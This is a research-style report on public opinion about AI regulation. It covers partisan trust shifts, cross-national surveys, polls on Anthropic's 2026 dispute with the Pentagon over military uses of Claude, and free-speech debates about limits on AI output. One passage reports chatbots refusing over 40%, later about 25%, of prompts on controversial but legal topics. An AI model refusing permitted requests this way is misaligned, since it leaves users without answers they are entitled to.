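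| Little or no confidence in | | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | All adults | 62% | 67% |
| | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | All adults | 59% | 59% |
| | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more skeptical of the government than Democrats. By 2026, Democrats were 13 points more skeptical than Republicans. Skepticism rose 20 points among Democrats and fell 9 points among Republicans, and because these shifts partly canceled out, the national figure rose by only 5 points. If the two groups were the same size, the combined change would be an increase of 5.5 points.

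The change of president can explain why the two parties moved in opposite directions more easily than news about AI can, since that news reached both. CBS News found a similar partisan gap when it asked whether government policy would ensure that people use AI appropriately. Most Democrats and independents doubted it, while Republicans were generally divided.

Confidence in companies also changed, but less. Democrats and Republicans were almost level in 2024 and 12 points apart in 2026. Democrats may have come to see AI companies as allies of the administration, although Pew's figures don't show why the gap grew. Views of companies can also shift when a new party takes power, so companies are not a neutral alternative to the state.

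### From trust to support for enforcement

If trust decides whom people choose, changes like these would have the following consequences:

1. A party wins the presidency, and its voters gain confidence in the government as a regulator. The losing party's voters lose confidence.
2. The losing party's voters become less willing to let the government enforce rules on AI, and the winning party's voters become more willing.
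3. Both groups may still want the rules themselves. A Democrat could want a ban on sexual deepfakes in both 2024 and 2026, but accept a federal agency as its enforcer only in 2024.

An agency could then keep the same overall support while its supporters and opponents switched sides after every election. Each new administration would have voters who wanted to weaken the agency.

Pew's American figures support the first step, but the second is much more doubtful. In 2024, 54% of Democrats lacked confidence in the government and 59% lacked confidence in companies. By 2026 they trusted the government less than companies, with 74% lacking confidence in the government and 65% in companies. If Democrats chose whichever institution they trusted more, they should have moved toward company rules. But four months later, in the AI Policy Institute's poll, they preferred federal safety standards to companies'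 own by an even wider margin than Republicans did. In October, Navigator Research found that 74% of Democrats wanted more regulation of AI, 13 points more than Republicans.

Supporters of the trust view can object that Pew asked about two different jobs. A Democrat might think companies build AI fairly responsibly but still not want them to judge their own safety, which was the company option in the institute's poll. This objection weakens the comparison, but it doesn't explain why the party with less confidence in the government was also more supportive of government standards.

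The likeliest explanation is that some people who lack confidence in a regulator fear it will do too much, while others fear it will do too little. The first group would probably want less state enforcement, and the second more. Republicans who doubted the Biden administration may mostly have feared that it would do too much, while Democrats who doubt the Trump administration may mostly fear that it will do too little. The Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026 supports this reading for the second group, since most voters wanted stricter rules and thought the administration was taking the risks too lightly. Pew's question puts both groups in the same category.

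### Wanting rules from a distrusted government

English, Posthofen and colleagues drew on YouGov surveys of almost 25,000 people in 12 Western countries, carried out between August and December 2025. Respondents chose which was more important: for governments to regulate AI effectively, even if this slowed AI down, or for AI to develop freely, even if this meant less regulation.

A majority chose regulation in every country where the question was asked. In Great Britain, 78% chose it and 8% chose free development. The split was 76% to 10% in Australia, 73% to 16% in Spain and 71% to 14% in the US. Support for regulation was lowest in Germany (59% to 19%) and Romania (55% to 20%).

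These answers don't follow Pew's trust figures closely. Pew surveyed all six of these countries except Romania, and found that 70% of people in Germany trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 65% in Australia, 57% in the UK, 55% in Spain and 44% in the US. Germany had the highest trust of the five and the least support for regulation, while the US had the lowest trust but 12 points more support than Germany. But among the other four, support tends to rise slightly with trust, so the lack of a clear pattern depends on Germany alone. Five countries are too few to settle whether trust explains support for regulation.

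If 71% of Americans put government regulation first and 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, then at least 38% hold both views (71 + 67 − 100). The two polls took place months apart, so the figure is rough, but many Americans want regulation from a government they doubt can do it well.

The YouGov question is limited as evidence about who should enforce rules because it offered freer development as the alternative to government regulation and left out strict rules written by companies. The answers are clearer evidence that people want limits than that they want the government to set them.

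In another YouGov question, which comes closer to enforcement, people outside the US chose between enforcing rules on large technology companies, even at the risk of annoying Trump, and easing off to improve relations with him. Respondents preferred enforcement by 75% to 9% in Great Britain, 64% to 11% in Germany and 53% to 15% in Italy, but by only 43% to 29% in Romania. English and colleagues acknowledge that Trump's unpopularity probably explains much of this support for enforcement. If so, distrust of the US government increased support for enforcement by other governments.

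Trust doesn't clearly predict whether people prefer government or companies. In Pew's survey, 64% of South Africans trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 44% of Americans. Yet in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans leaned toward government rules and South Africans leaned, if anything, toward rules from technology firms. Brazil fits a link between trust and preference better, since only 36% of Brazilians trusted their country to regulate AI and they also leaned toward firms.

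### What people in 47 countries expect

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of trust and AI regulation, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne ran it with some funding from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. Overall, 70% of people thought AI regulation was necessary, 17% thought it wasn't and 13% were unsure. In the 17 countries with earlier data, the share who thought it necessary was 71% in both 2022 and 2024. Brazil and the UK, two of those 17, both changed their governing party in that period. The stable average suggests that support for regulation is durable, though opposite shifts in different countries or parties could have cancelled out.

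India, which had the highest trust in Pew's survey, was the only country without a majority for regulation, at 48%. In Greece, where trust was lowest, at least 57% thought regulation was necessary. Satisfaction with existing rules probably explains some of the difference, since 73% of Indians thought current laws and safeguards were adequate, compared with 43% of people across all 47 countries. People who trust their regulator may feel less need for new rules because they believe the old ones work. This belief often rests on a general impression, as 83% of people in the study knew of no AI law or policy in their country.

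Gillespie and colleagues also asked who should regulate AI, and people could agree with several answers. International law had the most support (76%), followed by joint regulation by industry, government and regulators (71%), the government or existing regulators (69%), industry (65%) and a dedicated independent regulator (64%). Each option had majority support, so many people must have agreed with more than one.

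These answers differ from the same people's confidence in each institution. In emerging economies, 84% had moderate or high confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, and 65% had that much confidence in their government. In advanced economies the figures were 64% and 58%. Yet government led industry by four points as the preferred regulator, the opposite of what we would expect if people simply chose the institution they trusted more. The gap is small, and confidence in a company's products isn't the same as confidence in its rules, but the result suggests that many people who trust technology companies want someone else to supervise them.

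People wanted both the state and companies to act on rules for AI output. Between 86% and 88% agreed with each of three proposals: laws against spreading AI-generated misinformation, stronger fact-checking by news and social media companies, and ways for people to detect AI-generated content. These statements mention no downsides, so they are easy to agree with. But the results don't suggest that people who distrust officials want companies to handle misinformation alone.

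### Correlation and cause

Some figures in the Melbourne study seem to support the trust view strongly. People who thought current regulation was adequate were much more likely to trust AI systems. The correlation was 0.67, which means the two answers share about 45% of their variation. In the study's statistical model, safeguards and confidence in institutions were the strongest influence on trust in AI, with a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks.

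The model explains trust in AI systems, not people's choice of who should enforce rules on them. It also can't establish causation, because the researchers chose the direction of each influence and the model estimated only its strength. Good rules could make people trust AI, but people who already trust AI could also assume that the rules are good.

General optimism could influence both whom people trust to regulate AI and whom they choose to do it. In Pew's survey, people who were excited about AI tended to trust almost every regulator more. In Greece, 51% of excited people trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 16% of worried people. In Mexico, 56% of excited people trusted China to do it, compared with 32% of worried people. Excitement about AI gives people in Mexico no information about Chinese regulators, so general optimism probably explains part of this pattern.

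To show that trust changes whom people choose, researchers would have to alter trust and nothing else. They could tell a random half of respondents that a regulator had recently handled a case well, then ask everyone who should enforce a rule on deepfakes. If the informed half chose the regulator more often, trust would be a plausible cause. Pew's comparison of 2024 and 2026 is the closest to such a test, because a change of president altered trust sharply. It shows that the party in power affects confidence in the government, but not that this confidence determines who people want as an enforcer. Democrats' answers in 2026 suggest that it often doesn't.

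### Trust in the autumn of 2026

By the autumn, few Americans trusted any of the main options for enforcing rules on AI. Labow reported that in late September, 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said they could trust neither. Rasmussen Reports found a significant Democratic advantage on the issue among voters that month, so the parties' exact standing is uncertain.

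Trust in companies was no higher. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. In November, Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reported that distrust of Big Tech crossed party lines.

Demand for rules didn't fall along with trust. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Since 74% distrusted the companies' leaders, at least 60% of Americans must have both distrusted them and supported the standards (74 + 86 − 100). Some people who trusted the leaders must have supported the standards too. Even if all of the distrustful 74% did, the other 12% of supporters must have either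 trusted the leaders or given no answer on trust. At most 2% gave no answer, so at least 10% of Americans, out of the 24% who trusted AI leaders, supported the standards.

Distrust may affect what kind of enforcer people want more than whether they want one. In Navigator's October poll, 17% of Americans trusted none of the possible regulators listed, far fewer than the 39% who trusted neither party in Labow's poll. The questions differ, but many people who trust neither party could still name a regulator they would accept, most often independent experts.

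## When a company's limits and a government's demands conflict

Many Americans trust neither AI companies nor the government to handle AI well, but when the two disagree over a limit, one has to give way. Such a dispute played out in public in early 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the US military use them for two purposes and the Pentagon punished it. Pollsters soon asked Americans which side they supported.

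Governments usually want stricter limits on AI than companies do, as in xAI's lawsuit against Minnesota. This time the company wanted the limits, and the government, which was also its customer, wanted to remove them.

### From a contract to two courts

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed. Anthropic gave them looser terms than its other customers, including permission for offensive cyber operations. But the terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI weapons kill without human approval. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had only the contract to prevent a forbidden use.

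In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. The dispute then escalated:

- On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.
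- On 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused.
- On 27 February, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
- On 4 March, Anthropic received the formal designation.
- On 9 March, it sued in California and in Washington, D.C., under different laws.

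The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the California judge ruled for Anthropic on most claims. The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it, and that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under a separate 2018 law, by two votes to one. It held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

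On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would grant the request. The case is still unresolved as December begins, but the Pentagon hasn't waited. In September it was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A win in court could let Anthropic compete for contracts again, but it wouldn't reimpose the two limits on the military.

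### What each side argued

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders, not suppliers, decide how a country fights. Its spokesman Sean Parnell said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, as quoted in OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). Voters elect the president and Congress but not company executives like Amodei. If contractors could add their own limits to the law, the military's powers would depend on which company had the best product that year. A company could use the same power to stop the army from defending an ally that the company's executives disliked.

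The *Washington Examiner* opinion piece *In the Anthropic-Pentagon battle, the real autonomous weapon was PR* also argues that the limit on surveillance was unnecessary, because a contract for "all lawful purposes" would already have excluded mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander can't wait for a phone call during a missile attack. Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Anthropic's evidence in California showed that it couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The government didn't rebut this.

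Drawing on its knowledge of the product, Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human approval. It also argued that requiring surveillance to be "lawful" offered too little protection, because AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to address. That spring, some members of Congress wanted to stop the government from buying Americans' personal information from data brokers without a court order, according to the polling organization Data for Progress (2026). If such purchases remain legal, an agency could ask an AI system to combine the data into profiles of millions of people and still call the project lawful.

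Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This answers much of the objection that Anthropic was dictating military policy, because a seller who turns down a job doesn't control a buyer who can go elsewhere. Hegseth said he had many other vendors. Duffy reports in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that Anthropic's rival OpenAI soon announced a Pentagon deal, which OpenAI said included all the safety terms Anthropic had wanted. The objection would be much harder to answer if only one company made a model good enough for the job.

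Someone can believe that the Pentagon was entitled to insist on its terms and still think the punishment went too far. Refusing to buy from Anthropic is an ordinary commercial choice, but forbidding every military contractor to do business with the company could cripple it. The California judge accepted the refusal to buy and ruled the ban on contractors illegal. The polls often combine these issues in one question.

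### Four polls in sixteen days

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, commissioned the earliest of the four polls, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). The polling company Morning Consult surveyed people on 25 February, a day after the ultimatum and two days before any punishment, so respondents were judging a threat.

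The other three polls came after the designation. Morning Consult also ran the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports safeguards on AI. Data for Progress surveyed voters for Demand Progress, which announced the results in *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). The polling company Change Research published the fourth poll, *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), without naming an outside sponsor.

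| Poll | Dates | Sample | Sponsor | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25 Feb | 1,976 adults | ITIF | May companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | 53% may restrict, 29% full access |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 Mar | 2,200 adults | Americans for Responsible Innovation | What should the government do if a company refuses those two uses? | 41% negotiate limits, 16% ban the company from US business, 12% require the uses, 31% not sure |
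| Data for Progress | 6–8 Mar | 1,251 likely voters | Demand Progress | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations? | 53% disagree, 39% agree |
| Change Research | 8–12 Mar | 1,541 registered voters | None named | What should happen if a company doesn't want the military to use its AI for certain purposes? | 42% company decides, 23% compromise, 17% military may use it anyway |

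None of these polls found a majority for forcing a company to cooperate. But the two 53% figures measure different things, because a voter who wants Congress to settle the matter could oppose forcing a company to cooperate without thinking that companies should decide.

The company led by 24 points in ITIF's poll and by 25 in Change Research's, although only Change Research offered a compromise option. The company's share was 11 points lower in Change Research's poll than in ITIF's, and the military's was 12 points lower, so the compromise may have drawn about equally from both sides. But the similar leads may be a coincidence, since the polls used different wording and only ITIF surveyed all adults.

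Americans for Responsible Innovation's poll gives the least information about company authority. Respondents could choose to negotiate, require or ban, but not to leave the company alone, so some of the company's firmest supporters probably chose "negotiate". They had also just answered six questions about AI weapons and surveillance. The sponsor wasn't neutral, since its president, Brad Carson, was one of the former officials who asked Congress to investigate the designation, according to *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026).

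Demand Progress also had a clear position, but its poll question gave the Pentagon's case first, including the need to keep an advantage over China and Russia, and then the companies' objection to weapons that kill without human approval. That is a fairer test than most sponsored questions, though it named only one popular limit.

All four polls date from the first weeks of the dispute, before any court had ruled. They can't show whether the rulings, or months of news about AI agents hacking other companies, have changed anyone's mind.

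### The 50% who saw overreach

Among all adults in ITIF's poll, 47% viewed penalizing Anthropic as government overreach and 29% thought it necessary for national security. ITIF's press release gives these figures as 50% and 35% of Americans, which people often misread because those percentages cover only adults who had heard of the dispute.

After the correction, the poll no longer supports the claim that half the country objected, but the lead for "overreach" grows from 15 points among people who knew about the dispute (50 − 35) to 18 points among all adults (47 − 29). People who hadn't heard of the dispute must therefore have leaned towards "overreach" by more than 18 points. They had only the pollster's description to go on, so their answers are weak evidence about this particular case.

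In the same poll, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot. Thirty percent were unsure about supply-chain designations. On emergency laws to make AI companies comply, 45% were opposed, 35% were in favor and 20% were unsure. *Anthropic and US Government Split Is a Marketing Lesson*, from TEAM LEWIS, describes a marketing agency's March survey of 1,000 people, which found that most Americans were open to more AI in defense but undecided about whom to trust.

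### How party loyalty entered the answers

Republicans' support for companies fell as the questions came closer to the actual dispute. In ITIF's poll, 65% of Republicans agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government wants otherwise. Only 43% thought companies should be allowed to block uses such as autonomous weapons when the alternative was full military access "to ensure national security". Two weeks later, Change Research described Anthropic's rules and Hegseth's position and asked voters whom they agreed with. Among Republicans, 14% chose Anthropic and 62% chose Hegseth.

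Democrats moved the other way, from 58% on ITIF's question about restricting uses to 78% siding with Anthropic over Hegseth. The gap between the parties was 15 points on the first question and 64 on the second. Among all voters in Change Research's poll, 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% sided with Hegseth, and 21% weren't sure. Independents favored Anthropic by 60% to 17%, and even voters from military families favored it, by 44% to 35%.

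Hegseth's name in the question probably widened the gap, but the polls also differed in other ways. Between the two polls, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and the Pentagon carried out its threat against the company. Change Research also surveyed registered voters, who are likely to follow politics more closely than other adults.

Some of the Trump voters who left comments went beyond repeating the president, usually arguing that a company that takes a defense contract should let the government use its technology freely. One Republican compared Anthropic to a fork manufacturer forbidding customers to eat with their right hand. The comparison works if AI is a finished tool like a fork, but it is less convincing if the maker knows the tool fails in certain uses, as Anthropic said Claude would.

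### Support for the limit or for the company

Most people already agreed with Anthropic's limits. In ITIF's poll, 79% of adults and 81% of Republicans thought a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. On AI-powered mass surveillance, 54% of adults thought it was too dangerous and 30% thought it was necessary for safety. People may have sided with the company simply because it was defending limits they wanted.

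The poll by Data for Progress offers some evidence for this. Data for Progress asked the same voters about compelling access for two purposes, and 53% opposed it for military operations while 66% opposed it for analyzing citizens' personal data. Republicans supported it for the military by 55% to 36% but opposed it for personal data by 52% to 40%. A voter who believes that companies should control how customers use their products has the same reason to object in both cases, but at least 13% of voters (66 − 53) objected only when personal data was at stake.

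Voters who objected both times may have done so on principle or because they liked both limits. They could make up anywhere from 19% (53 + 66 − 100) to 53% of voters, so a large group could favor company control on principle.

The answers to ITIF's question about trust make such a large group less likely. When asked whom they trusted most on decisions about AI, 22% of adults chose an independent scientific or ethics review board, more than any other body. The military and AI companies got 14% each, and 25% weren't sure. Since 53% thought companies should be allowed to restrict military uses, at least 39% of adults (53 − 14) supported that right without trusting AI companies most.

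People can also agree with a limit without wanting a company to impose it. Among Republicans, 81% wanted a human to make every lethal decision and 43% supported companies' right to restrict uses, so at least 38% wanted the rule but didn't endorse a company's right to set it. Some were probably unsure, and others may have preferred a law. Daniel Castro, ITIF's vice president, argued for a law, saying that standoffs between the Pentagon and individual firms can't settle such questions. In Change Research's poll, several people who chose "something else" wanted Congress to set the limits.

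Democrats' answers also fit the idea that people care more about the limits on AI than about who sets them. In March they sided with a company against the Pentagon by 78% to 4%, yet in the AI Policy Institute's June poll most preferred federal safety standards to companies' own. Dislike of Trump can explain the March result but not the June one. In both cases they chose the side that would restrict AI more. Similarly, people in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment cared more about a rule's purpose than about who made it.

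A factorial survey experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several details of a short story, could test this directly. Everyone would read about a disagreement over AI weapons that kill without human approval. In half the stories, the company refuses to supply them and the government demands access. In the other half, the government bans them and the company wants to sell them anyway. Everyone would then say whether the company or the government should have the final say.

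People who care about the limit would choose the company in the first story, where it defends the limit, and the government in the second, where the company opposes it. People who think companies should control their own products would choose the company in both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% choose the company in the first story and 20% in the second. At most 20% of people can then believe in company control, because anyone who does would choose the company in the second story. At least 40% (60 − 20) would back the company only when it defends the limit.

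Researchers could also vary the company's limit. For example, they could ask about a company that refuses to let its AI help shoot down missiles aimed at a city. If most people still thought the company should have the final say, they would be supporting a general right to refuse, even when they disliked how the company used it.

The president's party should also vary across the stories. Republicans who supported Hegseth might back a company that refused the same demand from a Democratic administration, and some of Anthropic's Democratic supporters might then decide that elected leaders should have the final say.

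## Whether people see limits on AI output as censorship

Unlike Anthropic's two limits, which constrained a government, most output rules constrain ordinary people by stopping them from getting something they asked for, such as a joke about a religion or a fake video of a minister. Some people call that censorship and others see it as a safety precaution, partly because they disagree about whether a machine's output is speech.

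### Whose speech a limit restricts

A law on what chatbots may say could violate the rights of the AI system, its users or its developer. Brown (2026) examines each possibility in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*.

The AI system has the weakest claim to free speech rights. Rights protect the interests of whoever holds them, and many philosophers think current AI systems aren't conscious and have no interests. The legal scholar Tim Wu adds that speaking machines are communication tools that can't identify with the information they handle. Garvey, another legal scholar, objects that people also say many things out of unconscious emotion. Brown replies that people can still reflect on what they said and reject it, which AI systems probably can't do.

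Most opponents of output rules base their case on the user's rights. If a woman asks a chatbot for the best arguments against her government's climate policy, a filter can stop her from getting an answer. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that a law against AI output critical of the government would keep people from hearing arguments they might find persuasive.

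American courts have recognized listeners' rights. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Supreme Court acknowledged that denying a visa to the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel affected the First Amendment rights of Americans who wanted to hear him, though it let the denial stand. Mandel was a human speaker, however, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares AI output to a falling tree, which doesn't become a speaker because someone hears the crash. The comparison doesn't fit a chatbot's argument about climate policy very well, since a reader can check the argument's premises and change her mind. American courts haven't settled whether listeners' rights extend to AI output. The legal scholar Marco Bassini sees no reason to exclude it from the protection of the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it.

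The right to receive information can also support regulation. The philosopher Marciel, whose work Brown discusses, bases the right on citizens' interest in being well informed. On that basis, it could oblige a government to leave chatbots unregulated or to stop them from giving people made-up quotations.

Developers claim that choosing what a chatbot may say is itself expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about the Texas and Florida laws on social media, the Supreme Court reasoned that platforms make expressive choices when they decide which posts to show. By the same reasoning, a law that forced a chatbot to answer could violate its developer's rights. Brown doubts that every limit qualifies as expression, because users may see no message in a filter that ends a sexual conversation. Volokh and his colleagues concede that the question is hard when the model produces text nobody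 at the company could have predicted.

AI output has a human speaker once someone posts it. Brown's example is a fake video of Donald Trump kowtowing to Xi Jinping, which makes a political point even though the event never happened. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) sets out a similar view, that the First Amendment protects AI-generated content insofar as it bears on democratic self-government.

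Philosophers disagree even about labels. Chomanski and Lauwaert oppose laws that require labels on political AI content, because the more a label discredits a message, the more officials gain by investigating their critics for using AI. Fisher wants platforms to label AI content because users leave too many of the detailed choices to the model to count as the content's sole authors. She makes an exception for people who adopt the output as their own. Brown points out that posting a deepfake could count as adopting it, which would weaken Fisher's case for labels.

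### Stopping content before anyone makes it

Free-speech advocates object most strongly to limits that apply before anyone has done harm. Jacob Mchangama, in FIRE's *People want AI regulation*, contrasts "User Empowerment", in which the law punishes people who use AI for fraud or harassment, with "Preemptive Safetyism", in which companies or governments prevent AI from generating content they consider harmful. The second approach treats a satirist, a history teacher and a fraudster alike, because a filter can't detect what each will do with the result.

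In 2024, The Future of Free Speech tested chatbots with 268 prompts on controversial but legal topics, such as transgender athletes in women's sports, and the chatbots refused more than 40% of them. When the group repeated the tests in 2025, the chatbots refused about 25%.

Mchangama's main worry is political. He describes a German court that gave an editor a seven-month suspended sentence for sharing a fake picture of the interior minister holding a sign that read "I hate freedom of speech". The case shows that a democracy can punish someone for mocking a minister, though it concerned a meme rather than a rule for AI companies.

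Supporters of early limits can answer that punishment often comes too late. A court can convict a man who made a sexual deepfake of his colleague, but it can't retrieve every copy. Some makers are also hard to prosecute because they are anonymous or live abroad. This argument is much stronger for sexual images than for religious jokes, where the harm is harder to identify and the person who asked for the joke may be the only one who reads it.

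Political deepfakes are the hardest case. Mchangama cites studies from Princeton, the EU and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research center, that found no evidence that a wave of deepfakes changed election results in 2024. In *The AI Election Panic*, Calvet-Bademunt (2025) urges lawmakers to avoid outright bans for this reason. The evidence weakens the case for emergency measures, but video generators have improved since 2024. A fake confession can also ruin a minister's reputation without changing an election result.

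### What people allow humans and AI to say

Many people who defend free speech for humans don't extend it to AI. In an October 2024 survey by The Future of Free Speech, majorities in all 33 countries supported free speech in general, ranging from 54% to 88%. A median of 90% would allow criticism of the government, according to The Wire, an Indian news site.

The same survey, in which shared regulation was the leading choice almost everywhere, found much lower support for AI content. In every country, fewer than half of people supported AI generating content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag, and no more than 38% supported deepfakes of politicians. In the US, Reason's *Free Speech Support Is Eroding in America* put tolerance of sensitive AI content such as political deepfakes at 21.5%.

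Americans show the clearest contrast between tolerance for human speech and tolerance for AI output. Mchangama told Latham that a majority of Americans would let people insult the flag, but a much smaller share would allow AI to do so. On religion, 80% of Trump voters and 74% of Kamala Harris voters tolerated offensive statements by people, while fewer than half of Americans supported AI content that might offend believers.

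Part of this gap may come from how the questions were worded. Those on human speech were about what the government should be able to prevent, while those on AI were about what generative AI "should be able to create". Someone could think that a chatbot shouldn't insult the flag and still oppose a law against it, so the low figures for AI don't show majority support for state bans. Researchers could isolate the effect of AI with a split sample, asking one half about a cartoonist working by hand and the other about a cartoonist using AI.

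Attitudes to deepfakes don't follow general support for free speech. Hungary and Venezuela were among the five countries with the strongest support for free speech, but Hungarians were among the most tolerant of political deepfakes and Venezuelans among the least. Indonesia ranked near the bottom on support for free speech but was among the most tolerant of deepfakes. People may judge a deepfake mainly as a deception, so we can infer little about their views on fake videos from their views on offensive opinions.

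Tolerance of human speech can change quickly too. Mchangama's *The sharp decline in young Americans' support for free speech* reports that the share of Americans aged 18 to 34 who would allow people to insult the flag fell from 71% in 2021 to 43% in 2024. If this continues, support for human and AI speech could end up at similar levels because people have become less tolerant of both.

### Free speech against deception

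FIRE commissioned Morning Consult to survey 2,005 registered American voters online in May 2025 about AI in political messaging. FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) reports that 47% thought protecting free speech in politics was more important than stopping deceptive content, even if some got through. Another 37% thought stopping deceptive content was more important, even at some cost to lawful speech. The remaining 16% chose neither.

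Mchangama compares the 47% with 41% who put protection from misinformation ahead of free speech, but the 41% comes from a separate question. Answers to separate questions can contradict each other. FIRE's *Voters want AI political speech protected* (2025) reports that 77% of voters thought free speech should be the government's main priority in AI law, and 74% thought protecting people from misinformation was more important than protecting free speech, so at least 51% (77 + 74 − 100) agreed with both. Many probably approved of each goal as it came up, so the 47% to 37% result is better evidence of what they would give up.

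Eighty-one percent of respondents were concerned that officials could abuse rules on election-related AI content to suppress criticism of politicians. This seems to include people who were only slightly concerned, since Mchangama gives 69% for those who were at least moderately concerned. FIRE's *Americans worry about AI in politics* reports that 45% were very or extremely concerned.

Voters in the same poll also worried about AI content, and 60% thought that sharing it did more harm to elections than government regulation of it would. Only 37% put stopping deceptive content first, so at least 23% of voters (60 − 37) thought AI content was the greater danger but did not put stopping it first. They may have wanted a remedy other than restrictions, such as teaching people to recognize fakes.

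FIRE also found that 28% of voters said they would be less likely to share content on social media if the government regulated AI content, which it called a chilling effect. However, people often predict their own behavior badly, and the 28% may include some who would stop sharing the fake videos that such a law is meant to discourage.

In January 2026, FIRE asked about AI again in a survey of 1,000 Americans conducted by the Polarization Research Lab at Dartmouth College. The headline finding of FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) was that 92% thought it at least somewhat important for governments to protect free speech when regulating how people use AI to express ideas. The question didn't mention any tradeoffs, so people who support strict rules and people who want almost none could both agree.

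FIRE's *National Speech Index* (2026) found that about 41% of Americans were very or extremely concerned that officials could use laws on AI content to suppress criticism of elected officials. By comparison, 25% were that concerned about laws against comedians using AI for parody, and roughly 20% about laws discouraging people from sharing content. Americans seemed to fear the loss of political criticism more than limits on entertainment, although a ban on AI parody could easily cover jokes about politicians.

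Their suspicion extended to both parties. 47% had no confidence at all that Donald Trump would protect their First Amendment rights, and 34% said the same of Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California. Voters who trust neither have reason to oppose giving such powers to any administration.

### False information under different presidents

Since 2018, Pew has asked Americans whether the government should restrict false information online, even if this limits freedom of information, or protect that freedom, even if it means people can publish false information. It has asked the same about technology companies. Both questions include the drawback of each option, which makes the answers more useful than agreement with a one-sided statement. The questions cover all online content, not only AI output.

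The latest figures come from Pew Research Center's *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025), based on a survey of 5,123 adults in February and March 2025. Democrats' answers for 2021 come from Pew's *How Americans view government restriction of false information online* (2021). The other earlier figures are Pew's, as reported by Elizabeth Nolan Brown in *Fewer People Support Censoring False Information Online*.

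| Share wanting restrictions on false information | 2018 (Trump) | 2021 (Biden) | 2023 (Biden) | 2025 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the government, all adults | 39% | 48% | 55% | 51% |
| By the government, Democrats | 40% | 65% | 70% | 58% |
| By technology companies, all adults | 56% | 59% | 65% | 60% |

Democrats' support for government restrictions fell 12 points after Trump returned to office, while Republicans' support barely changed, from 39% to 43%. The gap between the parties narrowed from 31 points to 15. Republican support had also fallen when Biden took office in 2021.

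The president's party can't be the whole explanation. Trump was in office in both 2018 and 2025, yet Democrats' support was 18 points higher in 2025. A pandemic and a disputed election happened in between, and either could have made false information seem more dangerous.

Democrats' support for restrictions by technology companies also fell, from 81% in 2023 to 73% in 2025, while Republicans' support stayed at about 47%. Elections don't change who runs these companies, but Meta had just announced that it would end its fact-checking program, and some Democrats may have lost trust in how companies would use their power.

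Views on extremely violent content suggest a broader change in public opinion. Support for company restrictions on it fell from 71% to 58%, and support for government restrictions fell from 60% to 52%. Among Republicans, support for company restrictions fell 10 points, to 51%, a drop that distrust of an opposing president can't explain.

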